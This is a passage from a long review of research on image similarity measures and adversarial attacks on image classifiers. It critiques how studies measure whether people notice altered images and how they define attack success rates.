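These comparisons mix several causes, because networks that differ in training objective usually differ in design and training data as well. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, separated them. They used a kind of network that can both classify an image $x$ and estimate how probable the image is. Its probability for an image with label $y$ splits into two parts:

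$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

The first part rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of the images. The team brought the two parts to a comparable scale, then weighted the first by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$. They trained 11 versions, from $\alpha = 0$ (pure classifier) to $\alpha = 1$ (pure generative model), and compared them with people on six tests.

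| Test | What has to match people | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | The regions used to recognise an object | 0.3 |
| Gloss | Ratings of how shiny 50 rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| Altered photographs | Which images cause mistakes | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Choosing by shape when the two conflict | about 0.5–0.6 |
| BAPPS | Similarity of distorted patches | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10H | The spread of labels that people give an image | 0.8 |

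A mixture did best on all six tests. On BAPPS, the version with $\alpha = 0.6$ had the highest score on the two-way choice and nearly matched the best classifier on the same-or-different task, at 57.5% against 58.4%. The shape test supports the general claim less strongly. Reliance on shape rose steadily with $\alpha$, reaching about 0.7 in the best mixtures, compared with about 0.96 in people. Chang Ortega and colleagues measured closeness to people on more than one quantity at once, so the intermediate optimum presumably depends on including accuracy among them. Most of the tests used only two training runs per setting.

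The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, which may be the more useful result for similarity measures. After seeing the results, the team suggested that tasks about categories need more of the classifier and tasks about the image itself need more of the generative model. They conclude that human alignment is not a single quantity.

No single distance can serve both a search for copies of an image and a search for the individual it shows, two of the searches that Barz and Denzler distinguish. Suppose image A is a photograph of a corgi on a sofa, edited to show a different corgi, and image B shows the original corgi on a beach. Image A should be closer to the original photograph in a search for copies, but image B should be closer in a search for the individual dog. A single distance can give only one of these orders, however much data is used to learn it.

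### Fitting a measure to one task

If the purpose matters this much, one could adjust an existing measure to each purpose. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried this with LPIPS in *CLPIPS*. Twenty people each received ten target images. For each target, they rewrote a text prompt ten times to try to make an image generator reproduce it, then ranked their ten attempts by similarity to the target.

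Trinh and colleagues kept the network fixed and retrained only the weights that combine its layers. For a target $t$, an attempt $a$ and a lower-ranked attempt $b$, the quantity to minimise was

$$\max\{0,\; d(t,a) - d(t,b) + m\},$$

with a margin $m$ of, for example, 0.03. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.01. Once the gap reaches 0.03 the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

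This small change raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.432 to 0.524, and the intraclass correlation, a stricter measure of agreement, from 0.60 to 0.68. Both gains are modest. Trinh and colleagues suggest that LPIPS had given too much weight to fine texture, which their participants ignored in favour of content and style, but they did not test this explanation.

It is unclear how far the gain would carry over. Although the team split the data so that the training and test sets shared no targets, they list transfer to unseen images as untested. They also report an agreement of 0.68 in their results and 0.55 in their discussion. They call the measure personalised, but they trained one version for all 20 people, so someone who cares mostly about colour gets the same distances as someone who cares about shape. Because participants ranked their own attempts, there is no obvious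 way to measure how well two people would have agreed, which makes it hard to know how close 0.524 is to the best possible value.

### Images chosen to exploit the measure

A similarity measure used in an attack program needs more than good average agreement with people, because the program optimises against it, as it would against a realism score. Suppose the measure wrongly rates one in 1,000 altered images as unchanged. A program that tries 5,000 independent alterations has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one such image, and may well return it if it selects for a small distance and a wrong classification.

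An attack program can also search for such errors directly, and it has many possible changes to try. A colour patch 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high consists of 12,288 numbers. If a network encodes it smoothly as 768 numbers, there are at least 11,520 independent directions in which a very small change to the patch leaves the representation the same, to a first approximation. This follows from the number of dimensions alone, so it applies to any such network, however well it matches human judgements on a test set. It does not show that people would notice the changes, and a good measure should ignore the many that will be invisible.

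Several findings suggest that people can see some of the changes these measures ignore. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jagadeesh and Gardner, in which network representations identified the odd one out when it came from a different category but did not distinguish natural images from synthetic scrambled ones. A scrambled lizard might therefore pass a check for "same category", although no person would accept it as a picture of a lizard. *MAME*, a study of metamers (different images that look the same to an observer), found that networks and people matched well on high-level features but not in low-level processing. LPIPS also relies on the kind of classifiers that adversarial examples were first made to fool, so it probably shares some of their weaknesses.

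Better agreement with people might reduce the problem. AligNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, by up to 9.5 percentage points. But nobody had optimised those photographs against the corrected networks, so the result is only weak evidence of how the networks would handle a deliberate attack. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human alignment does not guarantee robustness. Trinh and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry, that users who follow a similarity score while rewriting a prompt may improve the score but make the image less like the target.

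### What a proven bound would cover

Mathematics can rule out one kind of manipulation. Suppose that a network $f$ never stretches the distance between two images by more than a factor $L$:

$$\|f(x^*) - f(x)\|_2 \leq L\,\|x^* - x\|_2.$$

A designer can ensure this by limiting how much each layer stretches its input, since the factor for the whole network is at most the product of the layers' factors. If the similarity measure is $d(r,x) = \|f(r)-f(x)\|_2$, then changing $x$ to $x^*$ alters its distance from a reference $r$ by at most $L\,\|x^*-x\|_2$.

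If the first patch in a two-way choice lies 0.4 from the reference and the second 0.9, then with $L = 1$ an attacker who alters only the first patch has to move it by at least 0.5 to reverse the choice. That distance is small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to changing every value of a 64×64-pixel colour patch by little more than 1/255. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the patch by about 3.5, seven times as far.

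The bound is also stated in terms of a pixel norm, so it offers no useful protection against a recolouring or a new pose. It guarantees only that a small change in the pixels produces a small change in the measured distance, which may have been wrong to begin with. Someone checking an attack needs a small distance to mean that the content is unchanged, which the bound doesn't guarantee. For example, a network that encodes every image as a list of zeros satisfies the bound with $L = 0$, and no attacker could change its answer, but it would also put the lizard and the snake at a distance of zero.

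## Whether people notice adversarial changes

People may notice a change even when its pixel norm or the distance between representations is small, so several teams have asked people directly. The teams asked different questions, and the early studies support weaker conclusions than those stated in the papers.

### Two early user studies

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* tested two attacks on ImageNet photographs. cAdv uses a neural network that adds colour to greyscale photographs and steers it towards colours that fool a classifier. tAdv adds texture from another image. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 598 workers compared attacked images with unaltered ones. They saw each pair for three seconds, then picked the realistic image. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for the best version of cAdv and 43.3% for the best version of tAdv. Guessing would give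 50%, so the paper concluded that workers had "a hard time distinguishing them".

The way the images were paired makes this conclusion doubtful. For each attack, the workers saw 600 different pairs made from 200 attacked images and their 200 originals. At most 200 of these pairs could match an image with its own original, so most must have combined two different photographs. The workers' choices depended heavily on what the attacked image showed. With one version of cAdv, they chose the attacked image 65% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck), but only 30% when it showed a photocopier.

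Someone who chooses by subject alone will pick the attacked image about half the time on average, which pulls the score towards 50%. If workers made nine out of ten choices by subject and always spotted the alteration in the rest, the score would be 45%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the alteration was visible to anyone who looked for it.

The scores were also not quite at chance. At least ten workers judged each pair, which gives at least 6,000 answers per attack. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points either way, so even 47.6% would be below 50% by more than the margin. The true margin is wider because many answers concern the same images, but the paper doesn't report it.

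*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. The attack uses a generative model to change one attribute of a face, such as its hair colour, and adjusts the edit until the program mistakes the face for a particular other person. In the user study, 77 participants saw an original and an attacked face for two seconds, then chose the more "reasonably-looking" one.

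In the hardest setting, the attack had to fool a program so strict that it would wrongly match fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Participants preferred the attacked face to the original in 39.14% of trials, compared with 30.27% for a norm-based attack. When the program was less strict, they preferred the attacked face in 45.42% of trials.

Qiu and colleagues describe 39.14% as "close to random guess", but they give a margin of 1.96 points for each figure. If this is the usual 95% margin, all three figures are clearly below 50%. The comparison between the two attacks, in which the edited faces did better, is more convincing because participants judged both against originals in the same way.

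Both studies measured how realistic an attacked image looks at a glance compared with another image. They did not test whether the change was imperceptible, because participants were not asked whether the image had been altered. A portrait with edited hair can look reasonable, and a genuine photograph of someone blinking may not, so judgments of realism don't show whether people noticed a change.

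### How *SCOOTER* tested six attacks

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues directly tested whether people notice adversarial changes. They had found that earlier user studies usually omitted basic safeguards, such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants were needed. Their own study divided 346 participants among six experiments, each testing one attack.

Three of the attacks change colours: cAdv, Natural Color Fool (NCF), and Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation. *SCOOTER* calls the last one SemAdv, but it is unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' *SemanticAdv*. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA alter a photograph's encoding in such a model. AdvPP, the attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, fits a generative model to the original photograph.

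All six attacked the same classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose this model so that tiny pixel changes would not be enough to fool it. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. Each showed only one of the objects on ImageNet's list. The team had inspected the photographs and removed or cropped any with watermarks, filters or other visible edits.

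The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had to pass several checks:

- They identified the digits in five colour-blindness test images, one of which contained no digit. A single mistake disqualified them. About 100 people failed, although all had reported normal colour vision. Many had named a digit in the empty image, so the team suspects that some were simply not paying attention.
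- They read an explanation of common image edits and then had to find the edited image in at least five out of six pairs. The team had made these edits by hand in an online photo editor, so that the examples would not favour any attack.
- During the main task, they met six hidden attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

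In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("Definitely Modified") to +2 ("Definitely Real"), with 0 for "Unsure". There was no time limit, and people averaged about seven seconds per image. The images were chosen at random, so a person might see an attacked image without seeing its original. All the attacked images had fooled the classifier.

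### The ratings

The table gives the share of the 2,966 photographs for which each attack succeeded, along with the average ratings.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
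| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.13% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |

People noticed all six attacks. Even for AdvPP, the least conspicuous, the average rating was halfway between "Unsure" and "Probably Modified".

The result for cAdv is very different from that of 2019, when workers chose cAdv images almost half the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the recolouring may have required stronger changes this time because it had to fool a hardened classifier. They also suspect that attack papers select flattering examples. The task also matters, since the earlier workers had three seconds and compared mostly unrelated photographs. The 2019 paper had dismissed Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts as unrealistic, but the *SCOOTER* raters found them less noticeable than cAdv.

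Ratings of real photographs also varied between experiments, although the photographs came from the same collection. They averaged 1.029 when mixed with NCF images but only 0.587 when mixed with AdvPP images. Raters who face subtle changes apparently become suspicious of every image, and they also took longer over each one. The gap between the ratings of real and adversarial images is 1.61 points smaller for AdvPP than for NCF, and just over a quarter of that difference comes from the lower ratings of real photographs. An attack's average rating is therefore hard to interpret without the rating of the photographs shown alongside it.

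In Fazlija and colleagues' data, attacks that succeed more often appear to be easier to notice, although the researchers conclude that the two do not correlate. The rank correlation between the six attacks' success rates and the mean ratings of their images is −0.83. With only six attacks, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A seventh attack, tested later, fits the pattern. It was designed to fool classifiers it has no access to, and it succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs. Its images had a mean rating of −0.518, almost the same as AdvPP's. The likely explanation is that larger changes fool the classifier more often and are also easier to see.

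An attack's average rating doesn't show whether individual images escaped notice, and some AdvPP images may well have. An average of −0.519 means that at least 16% of the ratings were 0 or higher. The share would be that low only if every rater who thought an image was modified answered −1 and everyone else answered +2. An attacker who needs only one image could generate many and pick the least suspicious.

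### Testing whether two averages are the same

Most experiments look for a difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Someone who wants to show that an attack is imperceptible has the opposite aim. Finding no significant difference with the usual test doesn't show that the images are indistinguishable, because a small or careless study will often miss even a large difference. If that result were enough, testing fewer people would make an attack more likely to count as imperceptible.

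An equivalence test avoids this problem by reversing the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin within which differences are too small to matter. In *SCOOTER* it is 0.2 points on the rating scale:

$$-0.2 \leq \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{attacked}} \leq 0.2.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{attacked}}$ are the average ratings of real and attacked images. The test starts by assuming that the gap lies outside this range. Two one-sided tests then try to reject that assumption, one for gaps below −0.2 and one for gaps above 0.2. The researcher may claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05, which means that the 90% confidence interval around the observed gap must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

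Three hypothetical studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree. The standard error is how much the observed gap typically differs from the true gap because of sampling.

| Observed gap | Standard error | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | No | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

The study in the top row is too imprecise to distinguish a true gap of zero from one of well over a point. The bottom row shows a real gap, but it is too small to matter under the chosen margin.

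None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The p-values against gaps below −0.2 were tiny, which only confirms that people did not find the attacked images more real than the photographs. The p-values against gaps above 0.2 all rounded to 1.000. Fazlija and colleagues write that these failures indicate a gap larger than the margin.

That inference does not hold in general because, as before, failing to show equivalence does not prove a difference. The imprecise study in the table's top row would also fail the equivalence test.

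Here, however, the p-values show more than that the test failed. A p-value of 0.3 would also have been a failure, but it would have left the question open. A p-value of almost 1 means that if the true gap were exactly 0.2, nearly every repetition of the study would produce a smaller gap than the one observed. One can therefore reverse the test to check whether the data rule out a gap of 0.2 or less. The reversed test's p-value is 1 minus the original, which gives 0.0005 or lower for all six attacks and about 0.00015 for the seventh, whose published p-value is 0.9998485.

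The six gaps support the same conclusion, since they range from more than five to nearly fourteen times the margin. The study therefore supports the claim that people noticed these attacks, although the support comes from the size of the gaps and the reversed test.

### Where the margin came from

The margin of 0.2 has a weaker basis. Fazlija and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing random groups of 50 participants from each of the three colour experiments, 50 million times, and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. It varied most in the SemAdv experiment, from 0.748 to 1.114 around an overall average of 0.921, so the largest deviation was just under 0.2.

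This procedure measures how much an average depends on which people take part, but not how large a difference must be to matter to an attacker or a viewer. The two could be very different, since a gap of 0.2 could mean that every image looks very slightly odd or that one image in twenty looks obviously fake.

The range also depends on arbitrary details such as the number of simulated groups. It tends to grow with that number, because more draws produce more extreme results. And if no participant appeared twice in the same group, as seems likely, the groups overlapped heavily. Two groups of 50 drawn from the 61 people in the cAdv experiment would share at least 39 members, so their averages would differ much less than those of two separate groups.

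These six attacks would have failed even with a margin of a full point, but the choice of margin would matter for a future attack with a gap of, say, 0.15 or 0.3. A better margin would be fixed in advance, based on a separate study of how large a gap must be to affect what viewers do.

### Automatic scores on the same images

The ratings can also be used to test whether a program could have replaced the raters. A *SCOOTER* experiment costs about £215 per attack, mostly in payments to participants, so even a moderately good substitute would be useful.

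Fazlija and colleagues computed eight automatic scores. Several compare the whole set of attacked images with the set of real photographs, using the DINOv2 representation, which Stein and colleagues had found to match human judgement fairly well. Fazlija's team also had GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model that newer models have since surpassed, rate each image separately. It used the same scale as the human raters and received much the same instructions.

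| Attack | Attacked images (approx.) | Fréchet distance | GPT-4o, mean rating | GPT-4o, share classed as modified | People, mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | −1.50 | 94.7% | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | −1.41 | 90.2% | −1.67 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | −1.51 | 88.7% | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | −0.63 | 61.4% | −1.16 |
| SemAdv | 420 | 1,329 | −0.91 | 89.1% | −1.06 |
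| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.50 | 29.5% | −0.52 |

Fréchet distance, where lower is better, gives exactly the reverse of the human order. NCF, which people found most obviously modified, has by far the lowest distance. It also has the best combined rank across all eight scores.

The number of images is probably part of the explanation. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets, and the two attacks with the fewest images have the two worst distances. NCF also succeeded on nearly all the photographs, so its output covers almost the same range of subjects as the real set, while AdvPP's 240 images cover far fewer. The comparison therefore can't show how well the distance would work with sets of equal size. A fairer test would use only photographs on which all the attacks succeeded, though there may be too few for a reliable distance.

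The other scores were less uniform. On the kernel distance, computed on the same representations, SemAdv came first, AdvPP second and NCF third. Recall and coverage, which measure variety, supplied 10 of NCF's 31 points in the combined ranking, although NCF would have come first without them.

Scores for individual images avoid some of these problems. The team compared the average human rating of each attacked image with 15 full-reference scores, which rate an image against its original and include LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. TOPIQ, a neural network that rates image quality, matched the human ratings best for four of the six attacks. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.459 for SemAdv and 0.267 for DiffAttack, but only between −0.06 and 0.14 for the remaining attacks. None of the other scores was reliable either.

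Some of this weakness may come from the human data. In the NCF experiment, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 attacked images, fewer than two per image. An average of so few ratings is very noisy, and no score could predict it well. But the small number of ratings can't explain TOPIQ's correlation of only 0.097 for AdvPP, where each image had about ten. The correlation was almost five times as high for SemAdv, which had about nine ratings per image. The raters also usually did not see the original image, so a full-reference score may penalise a new but natural colour that none of them would find suspicious.

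GPT-4o came closer to the human ranking of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.77. It gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the real photographs and a negative one to about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It failed mainly on AdvPP, where it classed only 29.5% of the images as modified and gave them a positive average rating, while the human average was negative.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a cheap first screen. At 2025 prices, rating 2,966 images would have cost about $4.90. GPT-4o can probably be trusted to reject crude recolourings, which would save the cost of a human study. Its approval is much less reliable, because it missed most of the changes made by the subtlest of the six attacks, which are the changes an attacker would most want to call imperceptible.

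### Conditions that made changes easier to notice

People in the study probably noticed more changes than they would have without warning, such as when scrolling through photographs or glancing at a sign while driving. The advertisement asked, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the best performers could enter a leaderboard. The instructions also explained that unnatural colours, greyscale and unusually sharp edges all count as modifications, so raters knew to look for them.

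This was a deliberate and reasonable choice for testing the strong claim that people cannot tell attacked images from real ones. The ratings do not measure how often people would notice the changes in ordinary use. To find that out, researchers could give people another task, such as sorting holiday pictures, and ask only afterwards whether anything had looked strange.

The choice of photographs and classifier probably had a similar effect. The classifier was hardened against attacks, and the photographs were among those it recognised most confidently, so the attacks may have had to make larger changes than usual. Changes made to fool an ordinary classifier could be harder to notice.

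Fazlija and colleagues tried to check whether their results depended on this one classifier. They ran the same attacked images through four ordinary classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. The count had almost no relation to the human ratings, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as evidence that their findings are not specific to the hardened model. But every image had been made to fool that model, so the check cannot show how noticeable the changes would be in images made to fool only an ordinary classifier. Finding that out would require making new attacked images and having people rate them.

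The participants were also younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and a disproportionate number lived in South Africa. Ratings differed somewhat between age groups, but no group rated the attacked images as highly as the real ones.

### What the attacked images showed

The study did not test semantic preservation, the other condition in the *SCOOTER* definition that depends on human judgment. Participants rated how modified an image looked but were not asked what it showed. The success rates therefore count every image for which the classifier's prediction changed, on the assumption that the correct label stayed the same.

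The assumption is fairly safe for some attacks. Three of the four ordinary classifiers still gave the original label to between 85% and 92% of NCF's images, which suggests that the objects remained recognisable in their new colours.

It is much less safe to assume that ACA's images still show the original objects. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 98.9% on the original photographs to 26.6% on ACA's images, and the other three classifiers reached only 30% to 36%. If the original objects are still there, ACA is remarkably good at fooling classifiers it was not designed to attack, but if many of them are gone, the classifiers' new labels may be correct. The raters could have settled this by naming the main object in each image.

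## How the definition of success changes the reported attack rate

An attack's success rate depends on the images, the model, and the rule for counting successes. If Fazlija and colleagues had asked their raters what each image showed, ACA's success rate might have been lower for the same images.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues applied several definitions of success to one set of images. Their concept-based attack generates a new picture of a particular thing, such as a specific corgi, and tries to make a classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class, such as "goldfish". They made 780 of these pictures using a ResNet-50 classifier, which ranked the chosen class first for 97.82% of them. Classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures rarely ranked the chosen class first, so the researchers also counted an attack as successful if the class came near the top. The table gives the results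 for DenseNet-161 alongside the rates expected if it ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random.

| A picture counts if the chosen class is | Success rate | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.26% | 0.1% |
| In the top 5 | 3.85% | 0.5% |
| In the top 10 | 8.72% | 1% |
| In the top 100 | 41.03% | 10% |

The success rate for the same pictures is therefore 0.26% or 41.03%, depending on the rule. Only the strictest of the four rules requires the classifier to give the answer the attacker wanted, and none requires a person to see a corgi in the picture.

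### Combining two percentages

The human-checked success rate is the share of attempts that fool the model and also pass stated human checks on the same image. For $N$ attempts, let $m_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ fools the model and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if its image passes the human checks. The rate is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i h_i.$$

Papers often report only the two averages, with $a$ percent of images fooling the model and $b$ percent passing the human check. These don't determine $H$, because they don't show whether the same images did both. They do limit it. $H$ cannot be larger than either percentage. The images that fail the human check make up $100-b$ percent of the total, and at worst every one of them is an image that fooled the model. This gives

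$$\max(0,\; a+b-100) \;\leq\; H \;\leq\; \min(a,b).$$

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik took 20 handwritten digits of each class from MNIST and tried to make a hardened classifier classify each one as each of the nine other digits, which gave 1,800 images per attack. Five annotators then had ten seconds per image to name the digit. With PGD, the usual step-by-step attack under a norm bound, 25.3% of the images fooled the classifier, and people gave the original label to 88.4%.

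About 455 images fooled the classifier, and about 209 lost their original label. If all 209 were among the 455, about 247 successes would remain, a rate of 13.7%. If none were, the rate would stay at 25.3%. The human-checked rate is between these two figures.

Fooling the classifier and losing the label are probably related, so the percentages can't simply be multiplied, which would give 22.4%. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik explain that a hardened classifier tends to return the digit the attacker wants for images that look like that digit. When they adjusted the attacks until most images only just fooled the classifier, PGD changed the digits so much that it no longer preserved their meaning. The true rate is therefore more likely to be in the lower part of the range.

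The distance between the two bounds is the smallest of $a$, $b$, $100-a$ and $100-b$, so the bounds are most useful when one percentage is close to 0 or 100. For PGD the distance is 11.6 points, and its range overlaps with the 19.5% to 29.4% range of an attack that warps the digits, so the published percentages don't show which attack has the higher human-checked rate. Each further check that a paper reports separately adds uncertainty. If 90% of images fool the model, 90% keep their meaning and 90% look unmodified, the share that does all three could be as low as 70%.

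The researchers also partly determined the human percentages by setting the strength of every attack so that about 90% of its images would keep their meaning. This makes the model percentages easier to compare, but the 88.4% for PGD depends on the chosen strength. A stronger setting would presumably have fooled the classifier more often and left fewer readable digits.

### Discarded failures

Every image from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's own attack fooled the hardened classifier, and people gave 92.6% of the images the original label. Since $a = 100$, the two bounds are equal, and the human-checked rate is exactly 92.6%.

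The 100% was guaranteed in advance, because the program generates many candidates and discards every one that fails to fool the classifier. From the rest, it keeps those in which a second classifier most strongly recognises the original digit, then selects the most probable of these under the model fitted to the original. PGD's 25.3% is calculated with its failures included, so the two rates have different denominators. If one candidate in five fooled the classifier, for example, the program's success rate per candidate would be 20%, and its human-checked rate per candidate could not be higher.

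Whether discarding candidates is fair depends on the attacker. Someone with a private copy of the classifier can test candidates at no risk and loses only computing time. But if the attacker has to upload images to a website that blocks an account after three rejected images, the rate per candidate matters much more, and the 100% figure could be very misleading.

Discarding also guarantees success only against the classifier that did the filtering. When the researchers tried the attack's images on four other digit classifiers and defences, between 18.5% and 61.4% of the images fooled each one. For the most resistant one, the human-checked rate is between 11.1% and 18.5%.

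### A human check that a perfect attack passes half the time

For their ImageNet experiment, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik used 1,000 photographs without people and counted any wrong label as a success. In the human check, which also differed, annotators saw an original and its altered version together for ten seconds and had to say which one a computer had modified. The attack passed if they chose the original.

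A person who sees no difference will make this mistake only half the time, so even a flawless attack would score about 50%. In the table, $c$ is the weight that Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's attack gives to fooling the classifier. The other four attacks change colours. The last column applies the bounds as if every mistaken choice were an image that passed an ordinary check.

| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 | Mistaken choices | Range from the bounds |
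|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0–2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 16.9% | 10.2–16.9% |
| ACE | 91.2% | 11.2% | 2.4–11.2% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 6.7% | 0–6.7% |
| Own attack, $c=20$ | 91.3% | 25.4% | 16.7–25.4% |
| Own attack, $c=5$ | 84.5% | 31.2% | 15.7–31.2% |

These ranges are only illustrative, because an undetectable image has an even chance of failing this check. If annotators either recognise an altered image with certainty or guess, half of their guesses are wrong, so the share of unrecognised images is twice the share of mistakes. For the attack with $c=5$, the share of unrecognised images is then 62.4%, and the range rises to 46.9–62.4%. For NCF, the share is 5.2%, and the range becomes 0–5.2%.

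People's judgments probably fall somewhere between certainty and guessing, so the doubled figures aren't measurements either. But these two attacks rank in the same order with or without doubling, and that order is the reverse of their ranking by model success. If a paper reported only model success, NCF would rank as the best attack in the table.

A better design would show each pair to several people. If all ten people who judge a pair find the altered image, they have clearly noticed something, whereas guessing would produce about five correct answers out of ten. The researchers could then decide whether each altered image passed, and count those that also fooled the model.

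Choosing between two photographs also doesn't test what they show. The digit annotators named what an image showed, while the ImageNet annotators looked for signs of editing, so the 92.6% and the 31.2% in the same paper measure different things. An altered photograph could pass the ImageNet test even if its subject had changed, as long as the new one looked natural enough.

### When any picture of the same dog counts

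The concept-based attack allows far more images than these attacks do, because a new picture of the corgi can differ in pose, viewpoint and background. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues tested it on 26 objects, including dogs, shoes and toys. For each object, they tried to make ResNet-50 return each of 30 chosen classes, which gave the 780 combinations. They varied the number of pictures that define the object and the number of candidates from which the program picks the best.

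| Pictures defining the object | 1 candidate | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.03% | 50.38% | 59.23% |
| 30 | 81.41% | 96.28% | 97.82% |

With a single candidate, using thirty pictures instead of one raised the success rate by 55 points. The wider definition probably accounts for much of this increase, but the two versions also differed in training. The researchers trained the model for about eight hours per object with thirty pictures and about 20 minutes with one, because longer training on a single picture can ruin the model.

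The number of candidates also affects the reported rate. DiffAttack, a rival attack, reached 84.23%, apparently with one image per combination. The concept-based attack beat this with ten candidates (97.82%) but fell slightly short with one (81.41%). The ten-candidate rate can't be calculated from the one-candidate rate, because some combinations must be hard for every candidate. If each candidate in the top row had an independent 26.03% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 95% of the time, but the actual figure was 59.23%.

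Five annotators voted on whether each generated picture showed the "same item" as the original. They could accept added or missing accessories, but had to answer "no" if the shape was badly distorted or a clear difference in colour affected recognition. The program can choose the best of ten pictures by either of two rules. The conservative rule prefers pictures that only just fool the classifier, and the aggressive rule prefers those that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence.

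| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 | Same item | Human-checked range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.82% | 96.54% | 94.4–96.5% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.82% | 88.08% | 85.9–88.1% |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 75.77% | 60.0–75.8% |
| Earlier attack from one picture | 59.23% | 80.41% | 39.6–59.2% |
| ACA | 6.03% | 28.08% | 0–6.0% |
| NCF | 1.15% | 18.59% | 0–1.2% |

The bounds are informative here because the leading percentages are high. The two versions of the concept-based attack fooled ResNet-50 equally often, but their human-checked ranges don't overlap, so the choice of picture lowered the aggressive version's human-checked success rate by at least six points. The aggressive version exists because its pictures worked better on other classifiers. NCF's success rate fell from 94.2% in the earlier paper to 1.15% mainly because the attack had to produce a particular wrong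 class instead of any wrong class, although the photographs were different too.

Such a wide definition also covers ordinary mistakes, since every classifier mislabels some unaltered photographs. When an attack slightly changes a correctly labelled photograph, the result can be compared with the original, but a new picture of the corgi has no original. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of ordinary new pictures of the dog. Someone who takes ten of them and keeps the worst will find a mistake about 89% of the time without attacking anything.

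This objection mostly doesn't apply to Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues' results, because they counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the class they had chosen. If the 20% of mistakes were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, at least one of ten ordinary pictures would be given the chosen class only about 0.2% of the time. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Seven of the 26 objects are dogs and four of the 30 chosen classes are dog breeds, so in 28 combinations the classifier only has to mistake one breed for another, such as a border collie for a collie. But even without those 28, the success rate would be at least 97.7%, so ordinary confusion can't explain the result.

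They defend the wide definition with two examples of how such images would be used. A person selling a banned firearm online wants a picture that gets past the platform's filter and still shows buyers the exact model. The background and camera angle don't matter to those buyers. The second example is a T-shirt with a print that misleads a detection system. The print has to look like a normal logo or cartoon character, but the character can be in any pose.

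I find no fault in the firearm example as a reason to accept new pictures, yet it brings back the problem of ordinary mistakes.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues note that any harmless label will do for the seller. The seller could therefore photograph the gun from a dozen angles and upload whichever picture the filter accepts. The platform suffers the same harm whether an attack program or a lucky angle fooled the filter, but only the program's successes are evidence that the program works. The baseline for comparison is the classifier's error rate on new pictures that the same fitted model produces without any attack, with the weight on fooling the classifier set to zero.

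The definition is also stricter than others because it doesn't accept attacks that add visible features of the chosen class, or even a whole object. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues exclude these because they damage the identity of the original. If a picture of a corgi also contains a goldfish, the label "goldfish" is arguably correct. They point out that attacks which carry over well to other classifiers often add such features, and that some researchers accept this. They give this difference as one reason for their own low success rates on other classifiers.

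### Which wrong answers count

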